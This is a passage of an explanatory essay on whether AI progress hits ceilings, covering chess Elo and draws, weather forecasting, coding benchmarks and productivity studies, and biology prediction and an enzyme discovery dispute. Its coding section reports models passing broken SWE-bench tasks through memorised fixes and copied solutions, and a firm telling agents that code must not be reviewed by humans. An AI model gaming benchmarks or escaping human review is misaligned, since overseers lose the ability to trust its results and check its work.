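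$$D = 400 \log_{10}\frac{S}{1-S}$$

| Share of draws | Best possible score | Largest Elo gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 512 |
| 70% | 65% | 108 |
| 95% | 52.5% | 17 |
| 99% | 50.5% | 3 |

If two programs draw 95% of their games and one wins all the rest, it is only 17 Elo points ahead. Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and can usually consult a program, already has this problem. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) reports that draws at the top became nearly inevitable, ratings stagnated, and the old Elo-based system barely distinguished between the best players. The sport's governing body asked for a new system in 2021.

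The best chess programs may draw so often because chess has a ceiling and they are close to it. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If they are right, nobody can beat a perfect player, and a program that almost never makes a losing mistake has almost nothing left to gain. But nobody has proved that chess is a draw, because working through every possible game would take far too much computation. Two programs could also draw because neither is good enough to exploit the other's mistakes.

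Draws also depend on incentives and playing conditions. Human professionals often agree to a draw because it is safe, but they drew less in the 2026 Candidates Tournament, where a win was worth much more to them. In *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026), Stockfish drew 1.1% of its games against itself at a weak setting and 16.2% at a stronger one, but that pattern didn't reappear on different hardware with newly written software. Changing the rules can reveal differences in skill again. Go's usual scoring prevents ties by giving one side an extra half point.

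Elo is also limited as a measure of progress because it compares players only with one another. If every program improved equally, no rating would change. Many valuable abilities are also relative. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who expects AI to spread slowly, applies this idea to business in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra. He doubts that "running a successful company" is a fixed ability, since a company succeeds by having an edge over its rivals, who can use the same AI. Cotra agrees that the standard would keep rising, but points out that people running companies without AI could no longer compete. An AI's success rate in business could therefore stay flat while its skill kept growing relative to an unaided person's.

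### Which ceilings move

The coin's floor of 0.21 applies to a forecaster who knows only the bias. A high-speed camera that recorded the speed and spin of each toss in mid-air would allow much better forecasts, so "irreducible" means irreducible with the information the forecaster has.

The weather limit is harder to move because, beyond a certain point, better instruments add less and less. Forecasters can still look further ahead by changing what they try to predict. Lorenz pointed out later in his career that some features of the weather, such as those connected with El Niño, are predictable more than a month ahead. Averaging many forecasts from slightly different starting states removes some of the random error, and Vonich and Hakim cite work that found skill up to about 23 days with this method. Neither approach can predict rain on a particular afternoon next month, but a farmer or a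 power company may not need that detail.

Limits on computation tend to matter less than they first seem to. Genewein and colleagues note that these limits often describe the worst case, and that approximate methods can do well with far less computing power. Chess programs, for example, play superbly without having solved chess. Genewein and colleagues also observe that simply giving a brute-force search more computing power fails in chess and in nearly every other realistic problem. The big gains came from cleverer search, which more intelligence can improve.

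Missing information usually slows progress without limiting how far it can eventually go. In the conversation with Cotra, Narayanan argues that AI will often have to learn unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organisations. That takes time, and people don't want to be the test subjects while an AI makes expensive mistakes. Cotra asks whether AI could learn general skills from games, code and simulations, where data is easy to get, and apply them in the real world. Narayanan accepts that if it could, this would count heavily against his view. Experiments could therefore resolve the disagreement, although Cotra notes that outsiders can't easily test this without knowing what a model was trained on.

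People can sometimes solve a checking problem by inventing a new way to check answers. Mathematicians once had to check every long proof by hand, but software such as Lean can now verify proofs written in its formal language. That works because mathematicians agree on what counts as a valid proof. Where people disagree about what makes an answer better, as they often do in philosophy or literature, software can't settle the disagreement, and it isn't clear what a ceiling would mean.

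Genewein and colleagues list physical and logical limits that no intelligence can escape, such as the speed of light and the existence of questions that no computer program can answer, but they concede that these limits are little help in predicting whether a superintelligence could do any particular thing, such as cure ageing. Most arguments from ceilings have the same problem, because it's much easier to show that a field must have a ceiling than to show that AI is already near it.

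### Whether human ability is a natural limit

Human ability is closer to the ceiling in some fields than in others. Anyone who knows the coin's bias can already forecast its tosses as well as that knowledge allows. The world chess champion is hundreds of Elo points below programs that may or may not be near perfect. AI weather models don't learn from human forecasters, and their limits come from the quality of their data and the behaviour of the atmosphere.

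Human level can still be a temporary barrier for AI that learns by imitation. A model trained only to predict what a person would do next gets no reward for doing better, and when the person would make a mistake, the model scores best by predicting it. But an imitator can do somewhat better than the people it copies. Suppose three people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time and make mistakes independently. The majority is then right 78.4% of the time, so a model that learned to give the most common answer would beat all three. The advantage disappears when everyone makes the same mistake, which is common on hard questions.

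To go much further than human examples can take it, a model needs another source of correction, which in games is the result. DeepMind's original AlphaGo first learned from human games of Go. In 2017 its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from only the rules and learned by playing against itself. It won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. If human skill had been close to a natural limit in Go, a program that ignored human games couldn't have won so easily.

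This problem is harder for language models, because much of their training consists of predicting human writing. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade, and they expect progress beyond human level to require other data. Training today's models on text that other models wrote can make them worse, but more capable systems might produce better material through simulation, search, or acting in an environment that responds to them. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stop near human intelligence, at least if many copies work together, because computers can run faster and remember more than people, and can copy what they have learned exactly.

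Those advantages help most where good work can be told from bad without relying on human opinion. A thousand copies of a model can try a thousand chess moves and keep the best one, because they can find out which it was by playing on. If they propose a thousand research plans and the only test is whether an experienced scientist likes them, they can choose among the plans only as well as the scientist can judge them. An early plateau near human level is therefore most plausible in work where human judgment is the only test. It would matter for AI research only if the choice of experiments stayed that hard to check.

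## Whether coding has a ceiling

AI has improved quickly at programming mainly because a computer can check much of the work. If a model writes a function that sorts a list, for example, a short test program can give the function the list 3, 1, 2 and check that it returns 1, 2, 3. Because the test takes a fraction of a second and costs almost nothing, a company can have a model attempt the same problem a thousand times, test every attempt, and use reinforcement learning to strengthen whatever led to a pass, without anyone reading the code. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, points out that most of the environments companies use for this training can also serve directly as evaluations, which ties the training closely to specific gains in performance.

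The argument for a ceiling on coding starts from the same fact. If progress comes from automatic checks, it may stop at tasks that can't be checked automatically.

### What tests leave out

A test covers only what its author thought to specify. A function that ignores its input and always returns 1, 2, 3 would pass the test above. More tests would catch this trick, but no finite list of examples covers every possible input.

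Large systems also have requirements that nobody has written down. Suppose a company asks for a button that exports its staff list. The file may have to open in the old spreadsheet program that the accounts department uses, leave out salaries, and not slow down the website on payday. A programmer who has worked there for years knows all this, but even a clever newcomer lacks that information, as does a model given only the request.

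Maintainability, meaning how easily other people can understand the code and change it later, is harder still to score. Bad structure causes problems only months or years after a programmer finishes the code, when changes take longer and introduce new bugs. A reward given minutes after a model finishes can't reflect those problems.

The evidence on how maintainable AI-written code is remains mixed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which AI made programs more complex or left developers with a weaker understanding of their own code, but also a controlled experiment that found no penalty when other developers later extended code written with AI help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that many but not all of the company's staff thought code by its model Claude was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as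 good by mid-2026. That is the opinion of people who build the model, and Anthropic doesn't present it as a measurement.

Lambert gives a related reason for doubt, arguing that agents are good at improving a single number but that balancing many goals at once takes a very different skill. He was writing about AI research, but large programs have the same problem. They have to be fast, secure, cheap to run and easy to change, and improving one of these often makes another worse.

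These arguments identify where the training signal runs out, but someone may find a new signal. The controlled experiment suggests one for maintainability, which is to time other programmers as they change the finished code. This would be slow and expensive with people, but AI agents could replace them. The risk is that a model trained this way would write code that AI can easily change but people can't easily read. A model can also discover many unstated wishes by asking or by reading old discussions of the program. The ceiling is lowest for a model that has to work from the written request alone, as most coding benchmarks require.

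### SWE-bench and its audits

The best-known of these benchmarks is SWE-bench, released in 2023. Each problem is a real bug report or request from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the project's code from before the problem was fixed, and must write a change. Tests that the model never sees then check the change. Some of them fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The rest already pass and must keep passing, to catch changes that break something else. Models at first solved a low single-digit percentage of the problems, and Anthropic says they saturated the benchmark within two years.

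Some of the original problems were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three reviewers for each. It kept 500 and published them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. The best score climbed quickly and then slowed, rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. On a chart, this would have looked like the start of a plateau.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) traces much of the slowdown to the test. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one problem, the tests look for a function called get_annotation, a name the description never mentions, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. Another problem came from a change that fixed three bugs at once.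 The description covers only one of them but the tests check all three, so models often fixed the bug described and still failed.

About 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, are flawed. A model that failed all of these and solved everything else would score about 84%, less than three points above the best score at the time. Models therefore had very little room left to improve legitimately, even though about a fifth of the problems were still unsolved.

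Some models solved flawed problems, apparently because the answers were in their training data. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 that the company considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called edit_only that the problem description doesn't ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django, the project involved, had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then checked models from three companies, and each could reproduce some original fixes or problem descriptions from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

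OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro. Its public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's automated review found 200 broken tasks, and its human reviewers found 249. An independent audit of the whole set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimates that a model can't solve 15% to 24% of the tasks from the information given.

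If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 70%. A score of 80.3% must therefore include passes on at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these passes come from tasks with tests so weak that they accept an incomplete fix. Copying is another cause. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' own histories. Errors in the test can thus raise scores as well as lower them, and nobody can tell from the total how large each effect is.

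The rise from almost nothing to about 80% on two benchmarks is still strong evidence that models got much better at fixing bugs. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain all of the rise, since METR's time horizons rose over the same years. But a saturated benchmark can't measure further improvement, so the ability it tests could be near its limit or far from it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that evaluations meant to stay difficult for years now saturate in months, so the same uncertainty will recur.

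The audits also give some support to the argument about unstated wishes. OpenAI explains that the original bug reports were part of long conversations between developers, and that a project's tests usually check one fix rather than define every correct one. When researchers separated the tasks from those conversations, a large minority became impossible to solve fairly. A human programmer given the same description would fail them too, but in a real job would ask for the missing details.

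### From 3 times faster to 52 times faster

Some coding tasks have a definite maximum, and one of Anthropic's tests is an example. Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

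The speed-up can't keep growing, because the program has to do some work to get a correct result and the computer has a top speed. If the starting code takes a time T₀ and the fastest correct program on the same machine takes T_min, the largest possible speed-up is

$$S_{\max} = \frac{T_0}{T_{\min}}$$

Suppose the starting code takes 100 minutes and no correct program could finish in under 1.5 minutes. The maximum speed-up is then about 67-fold. A threefold speed-up cuts the run to 33 minutes, and a 52-fold speed-up cuts it to just under two. The next model could save at most another 25 seconds. If later models all achieved speed-ups between 60-fold and 67-fold, the chart would show a plateau caused entirely by the task.

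The maximum speed-up also depends on how wasteful the starting code is. Code that uses 1% of a chip's capacity leaves room for a hundredfold speed-up, even without a better algorithm. Engineers have usually tuned the code that trains a large commercial model, because wasted hours on thousands of chips are expensive. If that code already used 40% of the chips' capacity, the same kind of tuning could make it at most 2.5 times faster. For this reason, Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on the starting code and isn't a real training speed-up. It considers it more informative to compare models with each other and with a person on the same task.

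The human comparison is also limited because it covers at most one working day. A researcher with a month might go far beyond 4 times. The result shows that Claude is much better than a skilled person with a day to do the work, but it doesn't establish the best that people can do.

### Success on open-ended tasks

Anthropic also tracks how often its programming agent, Claude Code, succeeds on its staff's real work. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, a routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude took about two hours to trace the crashes to a single debugging setting, which Anthropic says would normally take two to three days.

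A Claude model judged these sessions, counting one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted and the user didn't have to correct it. This standard misses bugs the user didn't notice and problems that appear months later. A judge from the same family of models may also share the agent's blind spots. These weaknesses make the 76% figure doubtful, but they matter less for the rise, provided the judging and the mix of work stayed roughly the same. Anthropic concedes that changes in the work can move the rates in the short term.

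### Code written and software released

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. When the company polled 130 research staff in March, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, and Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower.

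He and colleagues studied a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to merge twice as many pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change that other developers can check before it joins the main code. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. Other things also changed at the company in that time, so the researchers compared developers who used AI with colleagues in the same month. Their main estimate from this comparison was that AI led to 1.46 times as many pull requests.

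The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But the firm didn't limit its spending on AI tools and had many new projects, so He and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound for the industry.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work further, up to the release of finished software. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Together, the tools raised the number of commits (saved bundles of related changes) by 180%, the number of projects people worked on by 50%, and the number of releases by 30%.

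The 180% rise in commits includes the effect of agents that work unsupervised, but the 30% rise in releases doesn't, because the researchers couldn't isolate those agents' effect on releases. Without these agents, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain it with a model of a production chain, in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with more human effort. If the previous stage produces A times as much and the human effort stays the same, output at the next stage rises by a factor

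$$G = \left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Here θ is how strongly a stage depends on what it receives from the previous stage, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, is how easily extra code can replace human effort. The researchers estimated θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25 from the results for autocomplete, an early tool that only helps people type code. With these values, ρ is −3. As A grows without limit, the first term in the bracket vanishes and G approaches 0.25 to the power −1/3, or about 1.59. Even an infinite supply of code would raise output at the next stage by only 59%, and the stage after that would gain less.

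The table compares the measured gains with these limits. The last column applies the formula one stage at a time, starting from unlimited code. "Supervised agents" are agents that write and edit code while a developer watches.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Limit if AI only wrote code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | none |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +59% |
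| Commits | +36% | +109% | +32% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +20% |
| Projects | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | +9% |

Autocomplete is close to its limit at every stage from files to releases except pull requests, where it falls short. The agents exceed the limit at every stage. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to agents also helping with later work, for example by summarising changes for the people who check them. The model is simple and the fit is rough, and the gain in releases was 29% for users of Claude Code but almost zero for users of the two other agents. Still, the results suggest that the cap on output rises when AI takes over more of the stages.

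### Ceiling or bottleneck

These studies point more to a bottleneck around coding than to a ceiling on models' ability to code. Newer tools produced larger gains than older ones, which wouldn't have happened if models had stopped getting better at programming. Output grew fastest in writing code, and work piled up at the next step where a person had to review it.

He and colleagues saw human review become a bottleneck at their company. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from 19% to 84%. Among changes of similar size by the same author, AI-written ones took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to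 merging. Anthropic likewise reports that human review has become a new bottleneck there, as Amdahl's law predicts when only the writing of code gets faster.

But the review bottleneck depends partly on AI's ability. People review AI-written code because it may be wrong, and they could stop if it were reliably right. In Demirer and colleagues' model, better AI output needs less review, and humans no longer limit a stage once its output needs none. A review bottleneck that lasted through many generations of AI models would therefore be evidence of a ceiling on how trustworthy the code can get.

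Developers are already arguing about whether to remove human code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one side that sees human review as the obstacle to the promised gains and another that wants people to stay accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

So far, the results of having people review less code are reassuring but incomplete. At He and colleagues' company, the share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat as automated review took over. That makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but this measure would not reveal a slow decline in maintainability. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on its website, which human engineers had missed, and found that an automated Claude review would have caught about a third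 of them. The tool can therefore catch bugs that people miss, but most of these would still have got through.

Old code offers the best evidence for a ceiling on ability. At He and colleagues' company, adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. Old programs tend to contain years of decisions that nobody recorded, so unstated wishes should cause the most trouble there. However, the newer projects also used more modern technology, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of a project's age from that of its technology, or the effects of different generations of models. If AI's gains in old code stayed near zero while its gains in new code kept growing, the case for a ceiling would be much stronger.

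More software doesn't always mean more use, either. Demirer and colleagues checked four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months rose in none. The apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data don't show which. An AI company that writes code for its own research doesn't have to find customers for it, so finding users limits it much less than review does.

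## Whether biology has a ceiling

People who doubt that AI will transform every field often point to biology as a place where extra intelligence will soon stop helping. A programmer can test a change in seconds, but a biologist who switches off a gene may wait days for the cells to respond, and a doctor testing a cancer drug may wait years to learn whether patients live longer. A ceiling in biology wouldn't stop AI from doing AI research, which needs no living cells, but it would limit what very capable AI could do for medicine.

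Three limits could apply. Biologists' existing data may contain too little information to predict what a cell or a patient will do. There may be few important discoveries left that a cleverer scientist could make. And experiments may be so slow that faster thinking hardly shortens a project.

### Amodei's case for fast progress

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out an optimistic view in 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He starts from the economic idea that adding more of one thing helps little when something else is scarce. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and the same can be true of applying more intelligence to a task. Amodei calls the benefit of a little more intelligence the "marginal returns to intelligence" and lists five things that can limit it.

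One limit is the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Another is missing data. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are also so complex or chaotic that even a superb forecaster could predict them only slightly further ahead than an ordinary one. The last two limits are human institutions, which add delays through laws, trial rules and habits, and the laws of physics.

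Amodei thinks the main limits in biology are data, experimental speed and complexity, with human rules becoming important once clinical trials begin. He expects most of these limits to loosen over time. A clever enough scientist might invent a cell test that replaces an animal test, or an instrument that collects the missing data.

Amodei estimates that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years, about ten times the normal pace. That period would begin only once AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can run as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He bases the estimate on his view that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. His examples include gene editing with CRISPR, cheap DNA sequencing and mRNA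 vaccines. He argues that more talent could raise the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold, since the same few people often make several of them, many could have been made years earlier, and some of the best came from small, poorly funded projects.

A tenfold rise in major discoveries isn't enough by itself to justify the tenfold figure. If major discoveries account for half of progress and the other half continues at its old pace, overall progress speeds up only 5.5 times. Amodei avoids this problem by assuming that nearly everything else in biology follows from the big discoveries. That may be true over a century, but it's less certain over five years, because laboratories need time to adopt a new tool and learn something with it.

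He also doubts that biology could make 100 years of progress in one year, yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten, which would be at least as large a speed-up. The longer period helps because each round of experiments takes a fixed amount of time. If a round takes six months, one year has room for only two, and the second has to work almost perfectly. Ten years has room for 20, and thousands of laboratories could work on different problems during each round.

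### Objections to the estimate

Amodei's history of CRISPR supports his argument less than he suggests. He says that scientists knew about this bacterial immune system in the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Biologists did notice strange repeats in bacterial DNA in 1987, but nobody showed that they were part of an immune system until 2007. A crucial clue was that the DNA between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, and nobody could find those matches until enough viruses had been sequenced. A cleverer biologist in 1990 might have shortened the 25-year delay, but would still have had to wait for those sequences.

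Some scientists make repeated discoveries, which may show talent, as Amodei believes. But a famous discovery also brings a scientist more money, better equipment and stronger students. If those advantages explain the later discoveries, a million clever programs without laboratories would add less than he expects.

Other critics think Amodei is too cautious. They argue that AI able to match the best scientists would design much better AI, so it makes little sense to imagine ten years of work by systems only slightly smarter than people. In a footnote, Amodei accepts that AI will probably improve itself but expects the effect to be smaller than many imagine, again because he thinks returns to intelligence diminish. His answer depends on how much each of the limits he lists would constrain progress in practice.

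### Predicting how a cell responds to a genetic change

Biologists can now test whether AI predicts experiments well enough to replace some of them. A cell uses a gene by copying it into RNA, so counting the RNA from each gene shows how active that gene is. In a perturbation experiment, a biologist turns one or two genes up or down and measures how the activity of all the others changes. If a model predicted these results accurately, biologists could use it to test millions of genetic changes on a computer.

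Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven neural networks with some very simple rules. Five of the networks were foundation models, which had already learned general patterns from large collections of single-cell data. The main test used an experiment that increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes together, measuring the activity of 19,264 genes each time. The researchers trained the networks on all the single-gene results and half of the pairs, then had them predict the results for the other 62 pairs. They repeated this with five random splits of the pairs.

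The simplest useful rule, called the additive baseline, assumes that two changes don't affect each other:

$$\hat{y}_{AB} = y_A + y_B - y_0$$

Here y₀ is the activity of some other gene in untreated cells, y_A and y_B are its activity after each change alone, and ŷ_AB is the prediction for both changes together. Activity is on a logarithmic scale, so if one change doubles the gene's activity and the other triples it, the rule predicts a sixfold rise. The rule uses no results from pairs, yet all seven networks made substantially larger errors than it did across the 1,000 most active genes.

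Adding works well here because most pairs of genes behave almost independently. Out of 124,000 possible interactions, the researchers found 5,035 clear ones (about 4%), where the result differed from the additive prediction by more than chance would explain. A network could still have been useful if it had found these exceptions, but none found them better than a rule that always predicts no change. Several networks gave nearly the same prediction for most genes, whichever genes the biologists had altered.

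The networks also had to predict the effect of changing a gene that was never changed in their training data. On three further datasets, none consistently beat either a simple linear model or a rule that predicts the average of the training results. The best method was a linear model first trained on perturbation experiments in a different type of cell. Training first on unaltered cells helped only a little.

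This last result is evidence against a ceiling on prediction. If the data already limited every method, the linear model could not have improved on the same test. It improved because it had learned from more relevant experiments, which suggests that biologists can raise the limit by running more of them. The study is also narrow, since it used four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines.

Other comparisons mostly agree. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025), by three researchers at the drug company Pfizer, describes a simple baseline that beat the best deep-learning methods. In *Systema*, which used ten datasets and five cell lines, simple averages did about as well as three leading neural networks. One of these was GEARS, which *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with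 GEARS* had reported to be better than the alternatives. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues suspect that some of the comparisons in such papers were too easy, which could make a new model look like progress for years even if it does no better than a simple average.

Newer work has made the result less clear-cut but has not reversed it. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports a similar outcome on four datasets for a different task, predicting how a new group of cells will respond to a known treatment. But *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review of the field, cites recent benchmarks in which foundation models do better on other measures of success, and concludes that the question is still open. The choice of measure matters because a drug company may care only about the few genes that change most, while an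 average over a thousand genes mainly reflects accuracy on the genes that change little.

### How noisy measurements cap a score

Even a perfect model would not get a perfect score on these tests, because the measurements contain random error. Suppose each measurement is the true value plus an error unrelated to it. If V_true is the variance (spread) of the true values and V_noise is the variance of the errors, the highest correlation that any model can expect to reach with the measurements is

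$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{true}}}{V_{\text{true}} + V_{\text{noise}}}}$$

If the noise has half the variance of the true values, a perfect model's predictions will correlate with the measurements at 0.82. Two runs of the same experiment will correlate at only 0.67, because both contain errors. A model can therefore agree with an experiment better than a repeat run does and still seem to have room for improvement. Unlike the limit on guessing coin tosses, researchers can raise this cap by averaging repeated runs. Averaging four cuts the noise variance to a quarter and raises the highest possible correlation to 0.94.

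Measurement noise can't explain why the neural networks did worse than simple rules, since both were scored against the same measurements. Noise could matter more as models improve, because it caps the scores they can reach, and scores bunched just below that cap would look like a plateau, as they do on a saturated benchmark. Before claiming a plateau, researchers would need to repeat the experiments and work out where the cap is.

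### Larger protein models

Making protein language models larger has improved some of their predictions but not others. These models learn from the sequences of natural proteins by filling in hidden letters, roughly as chatbots learn from text. Meta's ESM-2 models, released in 2022, range from 8 million to 15 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The larger ones are better at predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape. But on ProteinGym, a collection of laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins, the 650-million-parameter version does slightly better than the 15-billion-parameter one when neither has trained on the measurements.

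A likely reason is that training rewards a model for predicting which sequences evolution has produced, and these aren't always the ones that work best in a laboratory test. As models grow, they can keep getting better at predicting evolved sequences after they have stopped getting better at predicting laboratory results. The plateau shows that extra size alone had stopped helping one family of models on one task. Training on laboratory measurements could still help, as perturbation data helped the linear model.

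The field's clearest success also depended on good data. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, followed decades of slower progress with physics-based methods and won its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It learned from a narrow, specialised set of data that scientists had collected over decades, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. No comparable data yet exist on how whole cells respond to change, let alone whole patients.

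### Anthropic's enzyme claim

AI may still find things in existing data that people have missed. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* reported such a finding from the company's new biology laboratory. Anthropic's scientists had asked Claude to search a large DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

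According to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*, about 950 copies of Claude worked in parallel for 21 hours. They identified more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out about 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. One copy noticed a long series of regularly spaced DNA repeats beside the gene for one enzyme. It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the scientific literature for earlier descriptions, then passed the candidate to human scientists. Anthropic says this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

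Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. NDTV's *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* explains that the enzyme was already in the literature, and that Anthropic claimed Claude was the first to recognise the repeats and an extra protein as parts of a larger system. Human scientists did all the laboratory work. Their first experiments showed that the cell copies the repeats into short pieces of RNA, but nobody yet knows what the system does, and the work had not been peer reviewed when Anthropic announced it.

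Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who had recently finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had already found the same system. According to *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, published by the Russian news site The Insider, he first came across the enzymes in 2022. His group identified the related RNA molecules more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, using the same 2022 experimental data that Anthropic said Claude had found for itself. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and papers to Claude. He told the Turkish news agency Anadolu that Claude also had access to project files in his Google Drive and to Slack messages, as reported in Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026). He says the overlap covers the same genes in the same viruses.

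Mestre doesn't claim to have proof that Anthropic used his work. He told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that information from his group might have reached Claude through training, but that he thinks it more likely that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. He also told Anadolu, according to Sabah, that the prompt set a narrow biological problem and that experts had already prepared the data. Anthropic replied, according to The Insider, that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its molecular biologists cannot access those conversations.

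What the case shows about AI depends on how this dispute is resolved. If Mestre's work reached the model, Claude may have recognised an answer it had already seen. If the result came mainly from expert guidance, AI sped up a search that people had designed. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, notes that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists and experts in the subject. If neither explanation holds, Claude found in 21 hours something that had taken a specialist group much longer, although the group had also been doing other work on the system.

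Even in the account most favourable to Anthropic, a human group had already made essentially the same discovery, so the case is poor evidence that AI can already discover things beyond human reach. It gives some support to Amodei's belief that there are discoveries still to be made in data people have already collected. Finkelstein thinks AI is better at finding something rare in a large amount of data than at imaginative breakthroughs, and growing DNA databases provide plenty of data to search. If this kind of discovery were reaching a ceiling, repeated searches of new data would turn up fewer and fewer systems worth testing.

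Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge. ART is at a stage similar to CRISPR's when biologists first noticed its repeats. To learn what ART does, researchers have to grow bacteria, infect them with viruses and wait for the results.

### A drug programme with unlimited thinking speed

An imaginary ten-year drug programme shows how much this waiting matters. Scientists go through 12 rounds of designing a molecule, making it and testing it on cells or animals. Each round needs two months of thinking and three months in the laboratory, so the 12 rounds take five years. Clinical trials take another five.

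If a ten-year programme includes two years of thinking, an AI that thought infinitely fast would save only those two years. The programme would run 1.25 times as fast, as Amdahl's law predicts. An AI that thought just ten times as fast as people would already save almost 22 of those 24 months, so further gains in speed would save little more. This limits how fast medicine can advance, not how good it can become, but the two limits could look alike to anyone counting new drugs over a decade.

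Speed is only one part of intelligence. The table adds other improvements one at a time, keeping the earlier ones. The figures are invented and give the months spent on each kind of work.

| Improvement added | Thinking | Laboratory | Trials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 36 | 60 | 120 |
| Instant thinking | 0 | 36 | 60 | 96 |
| Better choice of experiments: 4 rounds instead of 12 | 0 | 12 | 60 | 72 |
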